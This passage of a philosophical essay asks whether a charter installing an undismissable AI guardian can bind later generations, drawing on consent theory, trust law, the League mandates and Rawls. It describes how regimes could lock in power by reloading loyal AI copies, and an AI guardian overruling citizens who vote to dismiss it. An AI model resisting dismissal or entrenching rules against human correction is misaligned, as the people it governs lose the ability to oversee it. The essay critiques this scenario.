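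Madison saw no way to avoid these dangers except to accept that people can agree tacitly to established laws, and that others may infer this agreement "where no positive dissent appears". He added that Jefferson's scheme also needed tacit consent, because it relied on majority votes and no law of nature gives a majority the right to bind a minority. That right must come from an originally unanimous agreement to be ruled by majorities. Unless people who come of age later can accept that agreement tacitly, each of them would have to accept it expressly before any vote could bind them.

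Madison's reply to Jefferson is strong, but it cannot justify the charter in year 120, because a vote to dismiss the guardian is clear positive dissent. The decades before the vote are a harder case. Millions of people lived and died without trying to dismiss the guardian, and on Madison's view they might count as having agreed to it. Whether they did depends on the conditions under which silence or continued residence counts as agreement.

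### Making tacit consent free

John Locke thought that people consent to a government by remaining in its territory. *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian* (Otsuka, 2006) quotes David Hume's reply, which compares a poor labourer to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep. The man can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning, so his staying aboard does not show that he accepts the captain's authority. A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from one day's wages to the next is in much the same position in his own country.

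As a left-libertarian, Otsuka believes that people own themselves but have equal claims to the natural world. He holds that a government has authority over people only if each of them gives free, rational and informed consent. He accepts Hume's objection as it applies to existing states, and asks what would have to change for residence to count as consent. Everyone would need a claim to an equally advantageous share of the world's resources. A person who rejected every government could then acquire a plot of land and declare it a state of one. Few people would want to live like that, so there would also have to be a wide variety of small political societies, and everyone would need the means to move between them. Agmon lists another of Otsuka's conditions, a body above these societies that would settle their borders and keep the distribution of resources equal.

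Under those conditions, people who stayed would have turned down real alternatives. Otsuka accepts that they could then consent to strict or hierarchical rules that most liberals dislike. On his view, a town under a guardian might be legitimate, provided its residents could easily move to one without a guardian.

The charter covers everyone, so successors have no other town to move to. Like the man on Hume's ship, they have no real option to leave. A defender might compare the guardian to the body that Otsuka puts above his societies, which nobody could live outside either. But this comparison seems to expose a gap in Otsuka's theory more than it helps the charter. If consent by residence requires somewhere else to live, people cannot consent in this way to an authority that is everywhere.

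Bertram (2004), in *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?*, describes how Otsuka applies this account to Jefferson's problem at the end of *Libertarianism Without Inequality*. Otsuka recommends moving beyond Jefferson's proposal because a vote every 19 years does nothing for people who have only just become adults. Agmon develops this into what he calls the "lost generation" objection. If one generation approves a constitution and the next vote comes 19 years later, everyone who reaches voting age in between must live for up to 19 years under laws that their elders chose and that they have had no chance to approve.

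Tacit consent could fill this gap only if living in a country showed that everyone there consented, as it would in a world like Otsuka's, but then nobody would need the vote. Residence does not show consent in the actual world, so Agmon concludes that tacit consent either makes Jefferson's scheme pointless or cannot rescue it. Voting every four years would shorten the wait for the next vote, but a country that reopened its whole constitution so often might never be stable. Otsuka is less worried about instability, at least with votes every 19 years, and notes that a simple majority can change the basic laws of Britain and Israel but seldom does.

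Agmon also objects that a person's vote shows which outcome they prefer, but not that they accept the state's authority. His example is Mohanad, a Palestinian who became an Israeli citizen after Jewish forces captured his city in 1948. Mohanad never agreed to Israeli rule. He stayed because the city was his home and he could not have afforded to leave, and he votes because he would prefer a representative who will promote his interests. The successors might likewise elect governments, bring disputes to the guardian and ask for its protection while still rejecting its right to overrule them.

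If consent has to be this free and individual, almost no state has it. Agmon quotes the philosopher A. John Simmons, who wrote that if legitimacy requires unanimous consent, "no government will be legitimate". Bertram asked whether such results refute consent theory itself. In a comment under his post, the political theorist Jacob Levy replied that the problem must show either that consent theory is wrong or that no state could be legitimate.

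The charter may be worse than the French state even if, as a defender might point out, the French have not consented to their state either. Consent may come in degrees, as another of Agmon's examples suggests. He imagines two states of 100 people each. Nobody has consented to the first, and 50 people have consented to the second. On a strict view, both are equally illegitimate, because each rules somebody without permission. On a view that counts violations, the second is better, although having no government would be better still as far as this right is concerned. People who find the second view plausible have a reason to prefer states that leave room for real acceptance and refusal. France leaves some, since its voters approved a new constitution by referendum in 1958 and could do so again, but the charter leaves the successors none.

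### Whether the dead can rule at all

Some philosophers would say that the successors have nothing to consent to, because dead people cannot rule living ones. *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?* (Gosseries, 2021) quotes Ludvig Beckman, who takes this position. Beckman argues that a law applies only while the government in power affirms it, since "only the future can enforce the law on the future." Future people are free to change the laws they inherit, he argues, so if they keep one, it is presumably because they want it.

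Gosseries defends a version of this by comparing generations with nations. He says that ruling people means making rules for them and enforcing those rules. A state can make rules for conduct abroad, as French criminal law does for some acts by French citizens. France can enforce these rules because the offender may come home, or may own a house in France that the authorities can seize. A generation cannot enforce its laws on later generations, because its members cannot punish people before they break a law and cannot travel forward in time to punish them afterwards.

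Gosseries imagines an Armenian law, in force today, that requires special commemorations of the Armenian genocide in 2115 and 2215. If the Armenians of 2114 abolish the duty, the people who created it cannot stop them. In his terms, those people have bequeathed a rule to the future without ruling the future. When an old law survives, it may be because the living have implicitly enacted it again. Having the same law as an earlier generation does not mean being ruled by that generation, just as France does not rule Quebec merely because both impose French.

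This matters for legitimacy because, on one common view, only people under a rule have a claim to a say in making it. If the dead cannot rule, the adopters needed nobody's permission. Gosseries himself doubts that this should reassure anyone. Destroying an island keeps later generations off it far more reliably than passing a law against landing there, yet only the law looks like an attempt to rule. Earlier people can also enforce a rule by deprivation, which means removing what later people would need to break it. They can produce lock-in, where people can no longer change the institution or values they live under, and this may restrict freedom as much as any law.

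Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) argue that the dead can subject the living to their rule. They define subjection as being under rules that others issued to direct one's conduct and that someone can enforce. They distinguish it from influence with the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Latham Sholes introduced in the 1870s. Better layouts may exist, but so many people use QWERTY that switching would now be too difficult. Sholes has influenced everyone who types, but nobody is subject to him because he never commanded anyone to use his layout.

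Their other main case is an employee called Patty, who works for a large corporation. Senior management instructs her line manager to stop staff from using the bathroom outside scheduled breaks, and the line manager does so. Patty may never meet the senior managers, but she is subject to them, because the line manager accepts their instructions and has the power to make her comply. On what Magaña and González-Ricoy call the Mediated Subjection View, the dead can stand where the senior managers stand, with living officials in the line manager's place. This happens under three conditions:

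- Past generations try to guide the behaviour of later ones through legal rules.
- Officials in the later generations treat those rules as giving them reasons and guiding what they do.
- Those officials have effective power to enforce the rules, by coercion if necessary.

The United States Constitution meets all of these conditions. Its founders meant it to bind later generations, and Supreme Court justices still follow its text and sometimes appeal to the founders' intentions. Officials enforce the justices' rulings.

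Magaña and González-Ricoy accept that living officials could end the authority of the dead if they all stopped obeying. But all the line managers in a corporation could do the same to senior management, and nobody concludes that senior managers have no authority today. Inherited law also becomes harder to abandon over time because new laws build on old ones, and those who want a change must first win over enough of those who do not. People may therefore keep a law they dislike. This weakens Beckman's inference that they presumably want it, and supports Jefferson's view, against Paine's, that failure to repeal a law does not amount to consent.

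On enforcement, they concede that a police officer must live at the same time as the person he arrests. But an arrest also depends on the people who wrote the rule, created the police and defined their powers, all of whom may be long dead. An executor similarly carries out a dead person's instructions, although that person can no longer dismiss him.

Magaña and González-Ricoy treat subjection to the dead as a matter of degree, weak where a constitution is easy to amend or judges adapt it to new circumstances, and stronger where the text is rigid and judges follow the founders' intentions. Even then it is weaker than subjection to the living, since a dead founder cannot threaten an official who stops obeying. Both sides therefore accept that the living could end the rule of the dead, but they disagree about how to describe people who have not yet done so.

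### What a guardian changes

That shared assumption fails under the charter. Human officials belong to the generation they govern, and they can lose faith in an old rule along with everyone else. The guardian took its instructions directly from the adopters, and in year 120 it can still detect and stop a forbidden decision. It is the kind of enforcer Gosseries thought impossible, one who travels forward in time. According to Magaña and González-Ricoy, Gosseries considered "intelligent time bombs" that could react to later events and that later people could not reach, but he dismissed them as "too far-fetched". They answered that human officials already play this role. A guardian would fit Gosseries's description much more closely than human officials do.

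In the arrangement Forethought describes, operators would keep the enforcer faithful by storing copies of the AI's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) in several places and occasionally reloading the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. The essay compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to decide constitutional cases. Madison is an awkward choice, since he defended old laws on the ground that living people had not objected to them.

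On the Mediated Subjection View, the successors are about as subject to the adopters as anyone could be, because the guardian follows the adopters' commands and can enforce them. The rule of the dead usually softens as judges gradually reinterpret old laws and police officers quietly decline to apply them, but no judge or police officer does this with the contested-values clause.

A guardian would still seem to be ruling the successors if it made the forbidden acts impossible, for example by disabling every machine that could be used to remove the capacity for jealousy. Disabling the machines looks more like destroying an island than like passing a law, but the guardian would be carrying out a rule that the adopters issued to direct later conduct. Sholes differs from Patty's senior managers because he issued no such rule. Even if "lock-in" were a better word than "subjection" for what the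 guardian does, the successors would be no closer to having agreed to it.

The guardian also changes what we can infer from silence about the people who lived before the vote. Silence is evidence of consent only if people who objected would have been less likely to stay silent. Suppose, using invented figures, that under a constitution people can repeal, nine in ten contented citizens stay silent but only three in ten discontented ones do, because the rest campaign for change. A contented citizen is then three times as likely to stay silent as a discontented one, so an observer who initially thought a citizen equally likely to be either should put the chance that a silent one is contented at 75%.

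Now suppose that repeal is impossible and everyone knows it. Discontented people give up campaigning because it achieves nothing, and nine in ten of them stay silent, the same share as among contented people. Silence therefore gives the observer no reason to change his estimate of 50%. Real figures would be less tidy, and some people would protest even without hope. But silence is weaker evidence of contentment when objecting is less likely to change anything.

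The successors might openly approve of the guardian. Suppose that in year 90 they hold a sincere annual festival in its honour. Approving of a power is different from consenting to it. Consent gives someone a permission they would otherwise lack, so the person giving it must be able to refuse. A prisoner who likes his cell has not agreed to be imprisoned. The legal scholar Steven Winter (2024) argues that when later citizens accept laws their predecessors enacted, they implicitly affirm their own right to alter or abolish them. The charter denies the successors that right, so they cannot accept the guardian in this way. Even if the festival did express consent, it would not bind the people of year 120, for the reasons Jefferson and Paine gave about earlier generations.

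### How long constitutions last

Most constitutions do not last long enough to seem almost as binding as a guardian would be. According to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, only half last more than nineteen years, the term that Jefferson proposed. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* puts the mean lifespan at 17 years across all countries since 1789. In earlier figures from the same researchers, which the Illinois News Bureau reported, constitutions lasted about 10 years in Africa, 12.4 in Latin America, 19 in Asia and 32 in western Europe. By year 120, the charter would have lasted about seven times as long as the average constitution.

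Most of these constitutions did not end the way Jefferson wanted. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) treat the ambition of those in executive office as a principal threat to constitutions, and find that wars and other crises destabilise them. A president who discards a constitution to stay in power is not asking the living for their consent. The figures therefore show that somebody can usually break human entrenchment within a generation or so, but not that people agree to the constitutions that survive. Paine and Madison could treat silence as evidence of consent because they assumed that people were able to end the arrangement.

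In recent work on AI, researchers expect future institutions to last much longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so its supporters would never become less loyal. Two countries could set up an AI to enforce a treaty between them indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. A world government with a written constitution could use such methods to last for an extremely long time. Forethought adds that death has always limited how entrenched values can become, because people who hold them are eventually replaced by people who do not, and that advanced technology could remove this limit.

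Unlike the figures for constitutions, which come from counting, these are forecasts about technology that nobody has built. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about them. It considers how the United States might guarantee that its AI systems would never help it trample on other states. Because AI systems already help develop later ones, each system would have to refuse to build a new one that lacked the same guarantee. Developers have trouble steering even one system reliably, and keeping its behaviour fixed across many generations of systems would presumably be harder. They would also have to suppress the ability to modify an AI's goals, which many people regard as necessary for preventing accidents.

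Successors do not consent to the guardian by leaving it in place. If it remains faithful, they cannot refuse it, and if it drifts, they live under rules that neither they nor the adopters chose. An expiry date or a regular vote on keeping the guardian would give them a real chance to refuse, but the charter would then have to drop its no-dismissal clause. As it stands, the charter cannot rest on anyone's consent once its authors are dead. Its defenders would have to show that the guardian has a right to overrule people who never agreed to it, as a parent may overrule a small child or a court may overrule a thief.

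## Trusteeship: power held for the benefit of later people

A trustee holds power on terms that require its use for other people's benefit, and does not need their agreement to use it. If a woman leaves shares to a bank to manage for her grandchildren, the bank can sell the shares even though the grandchildren never appointed it and some of them may be born after she dies. A defender of the charter could therefore stop relying on consent and describe the guardian as a trustee for the successors. Courts have spent centuries deciding what happens when living beneficiaries want to escape a dead founder's terms, so trust law is a good place to test the no-dismissal clause.

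### How a trust works

In a trust, a founder hands over property to a trustee and sets the terms on which the trustee must manage it for one or more beneficiaries. Lawyers call the founder the settlor. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute for American states, the founder must intend to create a trust, the trustee must have duties to perform, and the terms must benefit the beneficiaries. A private trust must also have beneficiaries who can be identified now or in the future.

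The Colorado Bar Association's text of the code lists several duties that trustees owe their beneficiaries. Trustees must be loyal, so they may not use the property for their own gain, and they must manage it with care. They must be impartial between beneficiaries, for example between a widow who receives the income and the children who will receive the capital when she dies. They must also keep records and account for their actions. If a trustee fails in any of these duties, the beneficiaries can ask a court to make the trustee repay the loss or to appoint a replacement.

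A founder can relax many of these rules, but the version of the code put before the New Mexico Legislature does not let a founder excuse a trustee from acting in good faith. English law has a similar minimum. In *Armitage v. Nurse and Others* (1997), the Court of Appeal upheld a clause that freed a trustee from liability for any loss except one caused by its own actual fraud. But Lord Justice Millett held that trustees owe some obligations that no clause can remove, and that there is no trust if the beneficiaries have no rights they can enforce. The successors have no such rights against the guardian. If the guardian is as faithful as the charter's drafters intended, the successors may never have a loss to recover, but they still have nobody to ask whether it has understood its duties correctly.

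An agent, such as a lawyer selling a client's house, takes orders from a principal, who can usually withdraw the agent's authority at any time. A trustee follows the terms of the trust and may refuse what the beneficiaries ask. The guardian is not the successors' agent, since it refuses their orders. It might have begun as the adopters' agent, but an agent's authority normally ends when the principal dies, so by year 120 the guardian's authority would need another basis.

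Trusteeship differs from legal guardianship. A legal guardian makes decisions for a ward, such as a small child or an adult with advanced dementia, because the law or a court has judged the ward incompetent. A trustee needs no such judgement. Many beneficiaries are capable adults, and the trustee has power only over the trust property. A bank that holds a surgeon's shares in trust has no say in whom she marries or how she votes. Trusteeship looks like the better model for the charter in that the adopters had no evidence that their successors would be incompetent. But the charter gives the guardian power over the successors' own decisions, which is much closer to a legal guardian's power.

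### The argument and its premises

The argument from trusteeship has four premises:

1. Later people have interests that are now at risk.
2. They cannot yet speak for themselves.
3. Someone must therefore act for them.
4. A trustee's authority needs no consent from the beneficiary.

It concludes that people alive now may appoint the guardian to act for the successors, who need not agree.

Philosophers have found it hard to explain how present decisions can harm later people, though it seems obvious that they can. Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, gives the example of an energy policy that uses up resources. Any large policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive in the distant future will be different from those who would have lived without it. They cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would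 never have been born. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. According to the Blog of the APA's *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), most philosophers probably think they can overcome it. One way is to give rights to future people as a type, whoever they turn out to be, rather than as particular individuals.

A charter that lasted 120 years would affect who was born. If the successors can't complain that the charter harmed them, because they might not have existed without it, then the adopters can't claim to have saved those same people from harm. A defender could reply that the adopters were protecting whoever came later, but the successors could answer that whoever comes later also has an interest in governing themselves.

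Later people's interests are also hard to know. Thompson points out that we cannot be confident they will want national parks, or even that people far enough ahead will need renewable fuels. He thinks we can be fairly sure that they will not want toxic chemicals, foul air and chronic disease. We can be at least as sure of the interests the rights clause protects, since hardly anyone will want to be a slave. Nobody could be as sure, 120 years ahead, that people will have an interest in feeling jealousy.

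Later people cannot speak for themselves when the adopters vote, but eventually they can. By year 120, the successors have argued for three decades and have told the guardian what they want. A trustee acting for an unborn child has to guess what the child would choose, but once she is forty and says what she wants, the trustee can no longer justify a decision by her inability to speak. A trustee might still act for the successors' small children and for people not yet born, but this does not restore its authority to speak for the adults.

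Santos Campos (2024), in *The Semi-Future Democracy*, suggests testing claims about people in the distant future by remembering that we are the future people of the past. We can ask, for example, whether a dictator represented us when he spoke about his nation's future. Santos Campos finds that his students usually disagree about such questions, even when they all agree that we have duties to people not yet born. Having a duty to look after someone's interests does not automatically make you their representative.

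Thompson gives good reasons to think that someone should look after later people. Voters and politicians tend to prefer immediate benefits, representatives answer to people who already exist, and officials want results before they leave office. Democracies also tend to favour older people, who are more numerous. Several countries have created offices to counter this neglect. *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* (2024) mentions Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future, a commissioner in Wales and an ombudsperson in Hungary. But someone can act for later people by investigating, publicising and objecting, so we need a further argument to show that they need a representative who can permanently overrule everyone else.

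The last premise is correct as a statement of trust law. According to the Uniform Trust Code's comments, a founder can create a trust without the beneficiary accepting it or even knowing about it. She can do this because the property is hers to give, but the adopters did not own the successors or their future votes. Thomas Paine made much the same objection when he denied that one generation could own the next. A founder's power is limited even over her own property, and the comments list interference with the freedom to marry among the purposes that can invalidate a trust.

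Later generations would not have to submit to the guardian even if the adopters' gift was the guardian itself and the computers it runs on, which were theirs to give. A man who inherits a team of bodyguards can send them home, and he does not have to let them lock him in his house just because his grandfather paid their wages in advance.

### Who is the trustee, and for whom?

Much depends on who the trustee is, and one candidate is the present generation. People alive now control the climate, the public finances and the most dangerous technologies, and they ought to use this control with later people in mind. This duty could justify the adopters in restraining themselves, and perhaps in appointing a guardian to enforce the restraint while they live. It gives them no power over what the successors decide, because a trustee's duties to a beneficiary do not include a right to command her.

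Each generation might also be a trustee for the next. In *The Planetary Trust*, Edith Brown Weiss (1984) argued that humanity holds the planet's natural and cultural resources in trust for all its generations. As a beneficiary, each generation is entitled to use what it inherits. As a trustee, it must preserve the diversity of the resources and pass the planet on in no worse condition. *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* extends the idea to threats from weapons, biotechnology and artificial intelligence.

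If the guardian supervised a trust of this kind, the successors in year 120 would be trustees for the people of year 240, and the guardian would stop them from ruining what they were supposed to pass on. It would be acting for people who could not yet speak for themselves, and there would always be more of them. This is probably the best version of the trusteeship argument, and it supports the irreversibility clause. Courts have enforced something similar on a small scale. In 2014 India's Supreme Court allowed mining in the state of Goa only if a fund was set up for future generations, and it had experts work out a yearly limit on iron ore extraction.

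Calling the guardian a trustee does not settle whether it should refuse the vote on jealousy. A defender might argue that it refuses on behalf of the children whom parents want to have, since they are also unborn, but the successors have disagreed for thirty years about whether such children would be worse off. Nor does it help to say that jealousy is part of the inheritance. The successors voted to permit these births, not to require them, so humanity would become more diverse if only some parents chose them. If the change threatened to spread to everyone and could not be undone, it would fall under the irreversibility clause.

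Later people also need someone to do the supervisor's job, but it does not always have to be the same supervisor. The Uniform Trust Code separates replacing a trustee from ending a trust. Even if all the beneficiaries ask for a new trustee, a court must find that the change serves their interests and fits the purposes of the trust, and that a suitable replacement is available. These conditions are demanding, but beneficiaries can meet them. The charter does not let later people replace the guardian under any conditions.

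In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) also appeal to trusteeship, but their argument counts against such a supervisor. They argue that governments hold authority in trust for people "not yet present to claim it", and that decisions which later people cannot contest are therefore not fully legitimate. They also argue that legitimate authority must rest with identifiable humans who can lose their posts, and that having one AI review another does not meet this requirement. Whether only humans can bear this responsibility is disputable, since people might hold an AI to account by replacing it, but the no-dismissal clause also rules out replacement.

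The remaining possibility is that the guardian is a trustee for the adult successors themselves, which is the role it plays when it refuses their votes. These beneficiaries can speak for themselves, and they want the arrangement to end. Trust law covers this situation extensively, but English and American courts disagree about it.

### When beneficiaries want to end the trust

In the English case of *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a man left East India Company stock in trust for a child. His will directed the trustees to add the income to the fund and to hand everything over when the child reached 25. At 21, then the age of majority, the beneficiary asked for all of it, and the court held that he could have it because nobody else had an interest in the fund.

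Later judges extended the rule. Wilde (2023) explains in *How far does the rule in Saunders v Vautier apply to charitable trusts?* that adult beneficiaries of sound mind who are together entitled to everything in a trust can now end it if they all agree, whatever its terms. In an 1860 case, a man had left his manuscripts and £1,000 to print them, hoping the profits would help send his grandson to college. People doubted the book would make money. The grandson, by then an adult, preferred to have the £1,000 and was given it.

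Another case from that year, *Stokes v Cheek*, is closer to the charter. The founder told his trustees to buy annuities, which pay a regular income, and added that the beneficiaries must not take the money instead. The court let them take it anyway. Lawyers generally cite the case to show that a founder cannot exclude the rule by writing a clause against it. On this approach, the no-dismissal clause could not by itself stop the successors, because the rule overrides clauses of that sort.

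All the successors would still have to agree, and so would everyone else with even a possible future interest in the trust. The Alberta Law Reform Institute's *The Rule in Saunders v. Vautier*, a paper commissioned in 1969, notes that such agreement is relatively rare when there are several beneficiaries. Suppose a founder leaves money to his children, payable when each turns 30, and the share of any child who dies sooner goes to that child's own children. The grandchildren are probably minors, so they cannot agree, and the trust continues.

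The charter has this problem on an enormous scale. Some of the successors presumably voted to keep the guardian. Even if every adult had voted to dismiss it, neither children nor the unborn could have agreed. There will always be more unborn people, so if the trust is for all of them, nobody can ever end it by unanimous agreement.

In England, the Variation of Trusts Act 1958 lets a court agree to changes in a trust on behalf of children and people who cannot yet be identified, and American courts can appoint a representative to agree for the unborn. Some courts give less weight to people who might become beneficiaries later. Mishcon de Reya's *Saunders v Vautier, Rusnano and the recent amendment to Article 43* describes a case in which Guernsey's Court of Appeal let a sole beneficiary end a trust even though the trustees had a power to add others. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a private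 trust for a class of people is valid only if the class's membership will be settled within a fixed period, so a founder cannot create one for an endless series of generations.

The charter provides no court that could agree on behalf of the unborn. If the guardian decided for them, it would be deciding whether to dismiss itself. An independent representative might well conclude that the unborn would be better off with a protector they could dismiss once they were alive.

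A defender could compare the charter to a charitable trust, which serves a purpose instead of named people and may last indefinitely, but charitable trusts also have outside supervision. Wilde explains that in England the Attorney-General can represent charity in court. The Uniform Trust Code allows a court to redirect a charitable gift when its original purpose has become unlawful, impracticable or wasteful. A charity's founder can therefore bind property for a very long time, but some living institution can still intervene.

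American courts have deferred more to founders. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a Massachusetts court refused to let a beneficiary be paid earlier than the will allowed. According to LexPlug's *Claflin v. Claflin*, the court reasoned that people may attach lawful conditions to gifts of their own property, and that a delay might protect the beneficiary from his own extravagance. This became the material-purpose doctrine. Under the Uniform Trust Code, the founder and all the beneficiaries can end a private trust together. If all the beneficiaries act without the founder, a court must also find that no material purpose of the trust requires it to continue. Such a purpose often reflects the founder's doubts about a beneficiary's judgement or maturity.

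In *Saunders v Vautier is bad law and should be repealed*, Grant gives an example that makes the American approach attractive. A parent creates a trust to provide food and housing for a child with a chronic illness. Under the English rule, the child can end the trust as an adult and spend the money on drugs. The parent's wishes surely count for something. English lawyers usually say that the rule follows from the beneficiaries' ownership of the property, but Wilde reports a powerful argument by the legal scholar John Langbein that ownership does not justify the rule.

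The material-purpose doctrine is therefore the charter's best defense in trust law. The no-dismissal clause is strong evidence that the adopters wanted the arrangement to survive later objections, and they are no longer alive to join their successors in ending it. A court applying the doctrine might well refuse the successors' request.

Even so, the doctrine supports much less than the charter claims. It leaves the decision to a court, which can also change or end a trust if, because of unforeseen circumstances, doing so would serve the trust's purposes. If the beneficiaries could have ended the trust by unanimous agreement but only some want to leave, the court can release those who do and protect the others, for instance by keeping part of the trust going. The Maine Legislature's *§411. Modification or termination of noncharitable irrevocable trust by consent* includes a procedure of this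 kind. The guardian could similarly go on protecting the minority who wanted to keep it.

More importantly, the Massachusetts court deferred to the founder because the property had been his. The beneficiary had to wait for a gift, but meanwhile he could vote, marry and spend his own money. The successors' political freedom is not a gift from the adopters. If anyone is entitled to it, the successors already are, so they have a stronger case for deciding for themselves than the grandson had for receiving his £1,000.

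### Trustees of self-government

Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher, proposes a kind of trusteeship that avoids most of these difficulties. He thinks the living should act as trustees of the democratic process, not of later people's welfare as a whole. We do not know what later people will want, but we can expect them to need some way of deciding together. The more modest version of his principle says that each generation should leave the next at least as much capacity for collective decision-making as it has. He adapts this from John Locke, who held that people could take land for themselves if they left "enough, and as good" for others.

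Thompson permits earlier people to impose constraints on later majorities that are necessary to keep a majority competent, meaning able to form a settled and informed judgement. If later majorities had to be free to do anything they liked, even constraints they would welcome would be ruled out. A ban on disenfranchising people easily qualifies, and so does a ban on killing or enslaving them, since the dead cannot vote and slaves cannot vote freely. A ban on some redesigns of human nature might also qualify. A trustee of democracy should object if parents wanted children who would obey any order, but it is much harder to see how citizens without jealousy would be worse at governing themselves.

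The no-dismissal clause fails Thompson's test outright because the successors inherited the adopters' institutions with less sovereignty than the adopters had. The adopters were free to decide what power should stand above them, and they used that freedom to deny their successors the same choice.

Thompson's own trustees would be much weaker than the guardian. He models them partly on the tribunes of ancient Rome, who defended the common people and could veto legislation. His trustees could suspend a law that threatened later people's democratic capacities, but they could not overrule the government on their own. An independent court would then review their challenge. They could make governments publish statements justifying any harm to those capacities, and could recommend a constitutional convention to free the living from "the dead hand of the past". A trustee of this kind might sometimes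 have a duty to help the successors get rid of the charter.

He thought such trustees were more likely to have too little power to protect anyone than to have so much that they would abuse it. That was reasonable for a commission or a citizens' assembly in 2010. With a superintelligence as trustee, too much power is the more obvious danger. The charter tries to deal with this danger by assuming that the guardian is faithful, but a guardian can be faithful to the adopters' terms without being answerable to the successors.

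### The League of Nations mandates

Governments have tried trusteeship over whole peoples before. After the First World War, the victors took territories from Germany and the Ottoman Empire and divided them among themselves as mandates of the League of Nations. Article 22 of the League's Covenant described the inhabitants as peoples not yet "able to stand by themselves" in the modern world. It called their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilisation" and assigned that trust to nations it considered more advanced, which would act on the League's behalf.

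The arrangement had many features of a trust. The governing powers had to work for the inhabitants' benefit and report every year to the Permanent Mandates Commission. But the commission could not enforce its recommendations, and the inhabitants had little control over their trustees. The trustees' loyalty to the inhabitants was also a problem. Britain, Australia and New Zealand shared responsibility for Nauru, a small Pacific island, and set up a joint commission to mine its phosphate.

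The League also set no dates for independence. It sorted the territories into three classes according to how developed it thought their peoples were. Former Ottoman territories such as Iraq and Syria were supposed to need only advice until they could stand alone, and Iraq became independent in 1932. The League allowed South Africa to govern South West Africa almost as part of its own territory. South Africa kept control for decades after the League had gone, and the territory became independent, as Namibia, only in 1990.

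In practice, many of the mandates were hard to tell apart from colonies. The powers that judged these peoples unready to govern themselves also benefited from governing them, and could treat any disagreement as a sign of unreadiness. Jan Smuts, the South African general who helped design the system, had called the inhabitants of Germany's Pacific colonies barbarians who could not possibly govern themselves.

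The guardian differs from these trustees in important ways, since it has no commercial interest such as phosphate mining and its adopters were not conquering anyone. It might also have better judgement than the successors, but whether wisdom gives anyone a right to rule is a separate question. The charter still repeats the mandates' central mistake, and in one respect it goes further, because the adopters would be declaring people unready before they were born, while the League's members judged peoples who existed and could contradict them. The charter also binds people permanently, however capable they become. The League promised that its tutelage would end, at least for some territories, and the United Nations, which took over most of the remaining mandates, made self-government or independence an explicit aim.

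Trusteeship can justify protecting people who cannot yet speak for themselves, but it gives the guardian no authority over competent adults for their own good. If the guardian may overrule later generations at all, the justification must be what those generations owe to others, including the people who will live after them.

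## What justice between generations permits

Any generation can harm later generations, which can neither stop it nor bargain with it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of what generations owe one another. His theory should appeal to a defender of the charter because it includes duties that people have without consenting to them.

### Choosing without knowing your generation

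Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. In this imagined choice, which he calls the original position, the parties know general facts about economics, politics and psychology. They do not know their own class, talents, religion or aims, so none of them can choose principles to favour himself. They also do not know which generation they belong to. Someone who knew he would live early might vote to use up every resource, but the parties would not, because they might live late.

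The parties all belong to the same generation, whichever it is, so nothing they decide can change whether earlier generations saved for them. If they were selfish, they would therefore vote to save nothing. Rawls at first avoided this result by assuming that the parties care about their children and grandchildren. He later replaced that assumption with a requirement that they choose a rule they would want every earlier generation to have followed.

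The result is the just savings principle, under which each generation must pass on enough to establish and sustain just institutions. A poor society may save little and a richer one should save more. Once just institutions are secure, people need only maintain them and the resources they depend on. As *Why we need future generations* notes, this agreement avoids the problem that later people cannot repay earlier ones. Under this principle, the adopters would owe their successors things like working courts, fair elections and a habitable planet. The principle does not settle whether the successors may alter what they receive.

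Rawls also thinks that everyone has a duty to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and to help create such institutions when they can do so without too much sacrifice. He calls the duty natural because people have it without promising or accepting anything. If the charter is just, perhaps the successors must comply with it simply because they were born under it.

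That argument assumes that the charter is just, which is the point in dispute, and that it applies to the successors in the sense needed to bind them. The philosopher A. John Simmons imagines an institute that promotes the interests of philosophers, treats them all fairly and then demands dues from them. A philosopher who never joined does not seem to owe the money, however fair the institute is. The case for a state's authority is stronger because people who live side by side need common rules. That need clearly justifies a ban on killing. It is much harder to see why neighbours need a common rule, written 120 years ago, about whether anyone's children may lack the capacity for jealousy.

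Rawls did not think that later citizens are less free merely because someone else founded their state. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas complained that citizens of Rawls's just society could never repeat the founding act. Rawls replied, in an exchange quoted in *Sovereignty Across Generations* (Pellegrino 2025), that citizens have full political autonomy if they live under a reasonably just constitution, understand and endorse it, and "adjust and revise" it as circumstances require. A defender of the charter can use most of this reply, since being born too late to found anything is no injustice. But the successors cannot adjust or revise the charter, and those who voted to dismiss the guardian do not endorse it.

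### What free and equal people would entrench

The original position might still support parts of the charter. Samuel Freeman offers an argument of this kind for constitutional courts, which critics call undemocratic because judges can strike down laws that a majority has passed. In *Constitutional democracy and the legitimacy of judicial review*, Freeman (1990) answers that these critics treat democracy only as a form of government, defined by equal votes and majority rule. He thinks it is more basically a form of sovereignty, in which free and equal citizens hold the original authority to decide how they will be governed. These citizens have other equal basic rights besides the vote, and they could agree to protect those rights from their own legislature through judicial review, as a shared precommitment to remaining equals.

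This supports the rights clause. Parties who did not know which century they would live in, or whether they would be in the majority, would want protection against enslavement and disenfranchisement. They would have no similar reason to accept the contested-values clause, since they would not know whether they would value jealousy or want to be rid of it.

Freeman's claim is also conditional. He says that free and equal people could choose judicial review, and he discusses when it is appropriate. In Rawls's scheme, people design a constitution only after they have agreed on principles of justice and then learned general facts about their society. Whether a society needs a court to restrain its legislature depends on such facts, including how well its politicians respect minorities, and these can change a great deal in 120 years.

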